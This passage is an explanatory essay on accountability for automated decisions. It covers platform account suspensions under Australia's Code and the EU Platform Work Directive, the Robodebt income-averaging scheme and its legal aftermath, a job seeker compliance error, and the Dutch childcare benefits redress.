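The Code lets a platform suspend a worker before deciding whether to close the account, and even before sending the preliminary notice. The platform must then explain the suspension in writing, consider the worker's response within a reasonable time, and lift the suspension if it takes no further action. This protects passengers immediately while still giving the worker a chance to keep the account.

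Suppose a platform receives 100 reports of dangerous driving, of which 40 are true, and each takes two weeks to review. If the platform lets everyone keep driving, 40 dangerous drivers stay on the road for two weeks. If it suspends all 100, the 60 innocent drivers together lose 120 weeks of income. Cutting the review to two days would greatly reduce the harm under either policy, but it would take more reviewers, and Uber has only a few hundred staff in Australia.

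The platform has less reason to hurry during a suspension because the driver bears most of the cost of the delay. Paying cleared drivers their usual earnings for the time they were suspended would shift that cost to the platform. At A$1,000 a week, these payments would total A$120,000 in this example, or A$1,200 per report.

Suspending a driver also achieves little without a proper review. In January 2024 Uber blocked the driver in the May 2026 case after a passenger accused him of touching her without consent. Uber later let him back, telling him it had conducted a review, but the Commission saw no evidence of what the review involved. Uber had put passengers at risk if the complaint was true, and otherwise had left the driver without findings to rely on when the next complaint came.

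### Amsterdam and the Platform Work Directive

European drivers had already challenged similar closures under the GDPR. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers' cases against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Uber had closed accounts over suspected fraud and said its staff reviewed such decisions. The court held that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic, so the closures counted as automated decisions. In the Ola case, it ruled that drivers were entitled to information about the fraud scores and profiles the company generated about them.

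The Amsterdam judges and the Australian bench both examined what the human in the process did, not just whether one was involved. The Amsterdam cases depended on data protection law, which the drivers used mainly to obtain information, while the Australian Code regulates the account closure itself.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, is closer to the Code. It aims to improve conditions for more than 28 million platform workers, according to the Council of the EU's *EU Council formally adopts platform directive to improve working conditions* (2024). Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, and the staff who oversee the software must have the authority to override it.

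The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, which would have ruled out Ayyub's five-week wait. A worker can then ask for a review and must get a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay adequate compensation, which the Australian Commission cannot order. The platform must also take steps to prevent such decisions in future, including changing the automated system or stopping its use where appropriate. Under that rule, a courier who won a case like Ayyub's could argue that the platform must fix the rating method for everyone.

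Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a government misses that deadline, a courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on the GDPR and existing national law.

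## Australia's Robodebt scheme: debts cancelled one by one while the method stayed in use

The order that reopened Umair Ayyub's Uber Eats account didn't stop the company from rating other couriers in the same way. Australia's Robodebt scheme had a similar problem on a much larger scale. Between 2015 and 2019, a government department used an unlawful calculation to demand that people repay welfare benefits. If someone appealed and won, officials cancelled or recalculated that person's debt but kept using the calculation for everyone else.

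Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. Human Services ran it and paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink, while Social Services handled benefits law and policy. Much of what happened inside them became known through the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes.

### Income averaging

Australian working-age benefits depend on what people earn each fortnight, so casual and part-time workers report their earnings every two weeks. The tax office had the total that each employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains that staff at Human Services used to compare the two figures and examine the files with the largest differences, often asking the person and the employer for more information.

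Robodebt removed that examination. Its software divided the tax office total evenly over the fortnights it covered and treated the result as the person's income in each one. If this suggested an overpayment, the person had to explain the difference. Anyone who didn't reply, or whose explanation the department rejected, was given a debt, usually plus a 10 per cent "recovery fee".

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. Her job then ends and she lawfully draws a benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her employer's record covers the whole year and shows A$26,000, so averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. The debt is therefore

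$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1000 - 150) = 5525$$

The fee raises the calculated debt to about A$6,078, although she owes nothing. Her employer's record and her own report are both accurate. The flaw is inferring what she earned in a particular fortnight from a yearly total.

Averaging is harmless for someone with steady pay, and it can even make an error in the recipient's favour:

| Earnings over 26 fortnights | Time on benefit | Correct reduction in benefit | Reduction by averaging |
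|---|---|---|---|
| A$2,000 for 13, then nothing | Last 13 | A$0 | A$5,525 |
| A$1,000 throughout | All 26 | A$11,050 | A$11,050 |
| A$300 for 13, nothing for 13 | All 26 | A$975 | A$0 |

In the last row, the average of A$150 is just low enough not to reduce the benefit, so averaging misses a real reduction of A$75 in each of the 13 working fortnights. But the software looked for apparent overpayments, so only errors against the recipient led to a demand.

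Few recipients had the steady pay that would have made the method reliable. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, analysed departmental data for the inquiry and found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income from them, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Many people also received benefits for only part of the year. Students were especially exposed to errors because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

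Averaging wasn't always unlawful. Before Robodebt, officers occasionally used it, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the pay was regular. Human Services later defended the scheme by calling averaging a "last resort" for people who had not supplied better information, but failing to answer a letter is no evidence that a person earned the same wages every fortnight.

### Warnings before the launch

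Lawyers at Social Services advised in December 2014 that an averaged debt might not be consistent with benefits law. That year, Human Services tested the method by comparing averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand. Just over 95 per cent of the amounts differed, according to a summary of the inquiry's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The summary doesn't give the size of the differences, but the test was a simple, direct check on the rule, and the department ran it before sending any demands under the scheme.

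Social Services repeated in January 2015 that the proposal would need a change in the law. Human Services staff responded by taking the words "averaging" and "smoothing" out of a draft brief to the minister. The version that went to a Cabinet committee that March stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. Holmes concluded that this misled Cabinet.

A pilot in mid-2015 was a further warning. About 60 per cent of the 2,600 people in it did not respond when the department tried to contact them, a much higher share than officials had assumed when they costed the scheme. Because the department used averaging when people did not respond, the method would apply to far more people than planned. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it.

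Frontline staff objected too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor and the compliance help desk in early 2016 that the process did not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, who, Holmes found, failed to engage with her concerns.

### Complaints and the error rate

The online version of the scheme started in July 2016, and by December complaints about it were in the news. The Department of Human Services responded that about 80 per cent of its letters from the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20 per cent an error rate.

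Neither figure measures the share of debts that were wrong. The 20 per cent were people who received a letter but turned out to owe nothing. If the woman in the example had missed the letter, the department would have counted her false debt among the 80 per cent. To measure the error rate, staff would have had to recalculate a sample of those debts from fortnightly pay records, as they had in 2014.

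In early 2017 the minister in charge, Alan Tudge, made the system easier to use and required a manual step before it calculated a debt by averaging. Like the reviewers of Uber Eats couriers, the staff who did this could not question the rule itself. The department still used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of the debts it raised between 2017–18 and 2019–20.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation at about the same time. He asked Social Services for the legal basis of averaging, and officials at first withheld the 2014 advice. They then sent it with a new opinion that reached the opposite conclusion. They also falsely told him that Human Services had adjusted the process to meet Social Services' concerns. The Ombudsman relied heavily on an assurance from the head of Social Services that the scheme was lawful, and ministers and officials then cited his report as evidence that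 it was.

Human Services also hired the consultancy PwC to report on the scheme. Holmes found that the department's head decided not to take delivery of the nearly finished report because it was damaging.

### Terry Carney's ruling and the 431 others

Someone who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which could replace a department's decision with its own. Terry Carney, the law professor who later wrote about how few people appealed against these debts, was a member of the tribunal. Before deciding a Robodebt case in early 2017, he required Human Services to answer several legal questions and invited it to the hearing. Kyrou reports that the department did not attend, left two of the questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful.

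On 8 March 2017 Carney ruled that an average of tax office data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He ordered the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the legal power to obtain. He ruled the same way four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. In September he learned that the government would not renew his appointment. Holmes did not find enough evidence to infer that the government made that decision to prevent scrutiny of the scheme.

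Accounts differ on how many rulings went against averaging. Shorten, then minister for government services, told parliament there were 424 (*Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*), while Carney counts 220 rulings that invalidated the scheme. The inquiry's report, as cited by Kyrou and The Canberra Times, gives 431 decisions in which the tribunal was not satisfied with the calculation because the department had used averaging for all or part of the debt. The tribunal accepted averaging in about 114 others, so the department lost on this point about four times out of five.

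The 431 decisions vary in strength. Some held that averaged debts were unlawful, while others found only that the evidence in the case was too weak. They also date from 2016 to 2022, so the last came after the scheme had ended and could not have served as a warning. However, Holmes found that the 114 favourable decisions had not considered the laws and legal principles relevant to whether averaging is lawful.

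Social Services and Human Services could have seen the problem from a single ruling, because Robodebt applied the same rule to everybody and Carney's reasons did not depend on anything unusual about the woman whose debt he reviewed. If he was right that her averaged debt was invalid, so was every other debt based on averaging alone. By contrast, a hospital that suspects its sepsis model is getting worse needs a large sample, because any single miss could be bad luck.

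### Why the rulings changed nothing

The first level of the AAT heard welfare cases in private, usually with only the applicant present, and did not publish its decisions. Later applicants with the same problem couldn't cite Carney's ruling because they had no way of knowing about it. Other tribunal members might not have known about it either. Holmes found that Human Services, as a fair litigant, had a duty to tell them, but it didn't.

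The departments could appeal rulings to the tribunal's second level, which usually published its decisions, but neither took any of these cases through to a decision there. After one loss in May 2018, a Human Services lawyer advised against appealing because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach. Social Services discontinued an appeal in that case. The departments kept the method in use by accepting each defeat, much as Uber Eats avoided scrutiny of its process by conceding Tanzeel Ur Rehman's case.

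Staff also failed to read the decisions. The manager of the appeals branch told the inquiry that she had not read Carney's ruling and that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions per person per year, although the staff had other work. A clerk could have recorded the reason for each loss and counted those that mentioned averaging, without reading every decision.

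Her branch did keep summaries of the tribunal's Robodebt cases. She sent them to the department's chief lawyer in April and May 2017, and by 18 May they included Carney's ruling and a note that there were no grounds for appeal. Holmes found that the chief lawyer had not set up a system to track legal issues that arose from tribunal decisions. The head of the department, who by law had to take relevant rulings into account, did not hear about them.

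Human Services also had a legal excuse for rejecting the tribunal's reasoning, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind its members in later cases and some members had accepted averaging. But the department's own lawyers had found no error in the rulings against averaging. A department that accepts a ruling as correct has little basis for ignoring it in the next case, even if the ruling is not formally binding.

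Finally, stopping the scheme would have cost the government the savings it had announced, which the original budget figures put at A$4.77 billion.

### Two court cases

In April 2018 Carney published an article arguing that the debts had no legal basis. The article worried some officials at Social Services, who asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August the firm sent draft advice that averaging was not permitted. The department paid the bill but never had the advice finalised, and it did not reach the senior officials and minister who most needed it.

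Madeleine Masterton of Melbourne challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019. On 27 March, government lawyers advised that she had good prospects of winning the argument about averaging. The department then dropped her debt, which ended the case before a judge could rule, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022).

Her case also affected a second report by the Ombudsman. His draft included a section on whether the scheme was lawful. The new head of Human Services asked him to remove it, saying it might influence the court and that the department's legal position was "not uncertain". He removed it on 13 March. The government lawyers' advice arrived two weeks later, before the report came out, but the department head didn't correct what she had told him.

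Deanna Amato filed a similar claim in June. The government reduced her debt to zero as well, but Carney reports that it refused to pay interest on the money it had already taken, so the case went ahead. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared her debt invalid, ruling on a question that the tribunal had already answered hundreds of times in private.

By then the government's most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, had also advised that averaging was unlawful. The department took five months to send him the papers, his opinion arrived on 24 September, and the minister did not see it until 29 October. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, almost eight months after its lawyers' advice on Masterton's case.

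When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it said the government could have avoided the hardship by following the tribunal's decisions or appealing them to a court. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for agencies, *Learning from merits review*, now quotes that passage to explain why they should study the appeals they lose.

### Refunds and compensation

To correct the system, the department had to stop the calculation and also reopen the debts it had already raised. In 2020 the government decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the outline of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. This was simpler than recalculating the debts one by one, and it spared people from finding old payslips. Some recipients may really have owed money, which the government also gave up.

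Human Services had collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each. The class action settlement added A$112 million in compensation, less than A$300 per person before legal costs. Lawyers for the group returned to court after the inquiry showed how much officials had known, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The Federal Court had to approve the deal, so this compensation came in 2026, six years after the scheme closed.

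Two mothers told the inquiry about sons who had taken their own lives after the department pursued them for debts, and Holmes was confident there had been other such deaths.

Holmes estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to build, run and wind back, a net loss of A$565 million. That estimate dates from 2023, so it doesn't include the second settlement.

### The anti-corruption commission's report

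In a sealed part of her report, Holmes referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. In 2024 the commission decided not to investigate. According to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*, the commission thought it was unlikely to obtain significant new evidence and noted that it could not impose a penalty. After criticism of how the commission reached that decision, an independent reviewer reconsidered the referrals, and the commission opened an investigation in 2025.

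The National Anti-Corruption Commission published the resulting report, *Operation Myrtleford*, on 11 March 2026. A deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, questioned 39 witnesses in private, including the six people. She considered that the case did not meet the legal test of "exceptional circumstances" for public hearings. *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece in Independent Australia, argues that the report all but exonerated Scott Morrison, the social services minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, and Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services when the scheme began. It also argues that Kilgour gave too little weight to the benefits of exposing misconduct in public.

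Whether another department would miss the same kind of error today depends on the tribunal that replaced the AAT and on the rules for automated decisions. An investigation of six people's conduct cannot show this.

### New powers for the tribunal

The Administrative Review Tribunal took over from the AAT in October 2024. Besides its leaders' power to refer systemic problems, Kyrou, who became its first president, described four changes in his 2024 speech, while the law was still before parliament:

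- The president can send a case that raises an important issue to a senior panel. Other members must generally consider the panel's decision when they decide similar cases.
- The tribunal can order a department to attend a hearing, which Carney could only invite it to do.
- It must publish a decision if the president considers that it involves a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for government policy.
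- The Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that can investigate systemic problems, returns. The government had cut its funding in the 2015–16 budget, the same budget that introduced Robodebt.

Kyrou thinks these powers would have exposed the problem in 2017. A senior member would have reported Carney's ruling to the president, who could have sent the next averaging case to the panel and alerted ministers and the council at the same time. The department could still have avoided a panel decision by settling that case, as it did with Masterton, but the settlement would not have stopped the council's investigation.

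This seems right for a flaw the tribunal has already recognised, but it is less certain that members would notice one that appeared in a few scattered cases. Over the period Holmes counted, the 545 averaging decisions were less than 1 per cent of the tribunal's work, assuming it decided 13,000 cases a year. The new powers also depend on appeals, which only a small minority of people make. And if a law prescribes the flawed rule, as it does for older Australians' home care funding, the tribunal may have to uphold the result.

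The Administrative Review Council is operating again. Its inquiry into how people challenge welfare decisions covers the role of the senior panel, according to its *Social Security Issues Paper*.

### Published rules and an auditing body

In recommendation 17.1, Holmes also asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions. She said people should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain on their websites in plain language that they use automation and how it works, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. In recommendation 17.2, she asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit these systems.

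The Australian Government counts 56 recommendations and accepted all of them, at least in principle. The inquiry's own list has one more, a proposal to end the blanket exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom of information law. The government rejected that proposal. Carney regrets the rejection but still believes that the changes rule out another Robodebt.

By late 2026 the framework did not exist. Public consultation had ended in January 2025, and the Attorney-General's Department had not announced when it would publish a draft, according to the Vietnamese news report *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (Tin Tức, 2026). In September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when a system had made a decision, explain the basis for it and guarantee a right to review. The bill was still before the lower house in November.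 There was also no auditing body, and the Centre for Public Integrity, a research organisation, was calling for one with powers to inspect and investigate.

Without a new law, agencies have been slow to disclose their use of automated decisions. In October 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Four disclosed that they used automation, nine mentioned it without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. None had published its policies on automation. The health department was among the four that disclosed their use, but the Ombudsman found that its aged care tool had not followed two of the inquiry's recommendations.

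Publishing the rules would probably not have stopped Robodebt, though it would help with a system that nobody outside understands. Welfare groups had worked out by January 2017 that the department was averaging incomes, and had objected to it. They didn't have the 2014 legal advice, the 95 per cent test result or the tribunal's rulings. An auditor would need the power to demand such documents and some way of knowing that it had received them all. Officials misled the Ombudsman when he asked for legal advice, so Holmes also recommended a legal duty on public servants to use their best endeavours to help his investigations.

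### A missing discretion in job seeker compliance

An error can go unnoticed even when nobody hides it, as happened in another Australian welfare system. People who receive unemployment benefits must meet obligations such as applying for jobs, and a largely automated system penalises those who repeatedly fail to. The most serious penalty is cancellation of the benefit. A change in the law in April 2022 required officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling and allowed them to decide not to cancel, but nobody built that step into the process. Outside lawyers found the omission in September 2023.

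The software had not changed during those 17 months and still did what its designers had intended. But the law had changed, so checking the software's accuracy against the old specification would have found nothing wrong. The number of cancellations would not have revealed the problem either, because to challenge a decision, an affected person would have had to know that the law now allowed officials to make an exception and that nobody had considered making one for her. A simpler safeguard would be to list the legal provision behind each automated step and recheck the step whenever parliament amends that provision.

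The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2025 that the employment department had kept cancelling payments until July 2024, ten months after the error was found, and that 964 people had lost their payments in this way since April 2022. Some of them might have lost their payments even if their cases had been properly considered. Working out which ones would require someone to consider each case years later, with whatever evidence of the person's circumstances is left.

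### Redress in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows the harm that late correction can do. For years the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters over small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution, and demanded that they repay a whole year's benefit or more. It also used a learned risk model to select claims for checking, with the applicant's nationality as one of the inputs. Families lost homes and jobs, and the authorities placed some of their children in care. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

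The Dutch government offered each wronged parent a flat payment of at least €30,000, then individually assessed those with greater losses. The flat payment was meant to bring help quickly, but the large sum also attracted many applications. Nearly 70,000 people applied, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. The minimum payments to those victims alone total at least €1.2 billion. The government had set aside about €500 million in 2020, and later estimates of the total cost ran to several billion.

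Much of the difficulty is in assessing individual cases. While Australia could reduce an averaged debt to zero and look up what the person had paid, a Dutch caseworker has to judge whether a family would have kept its house without the tax authority's demands, often more than ten years later and from incomplete files. In 2025 many parents were still waiting for that assessment.
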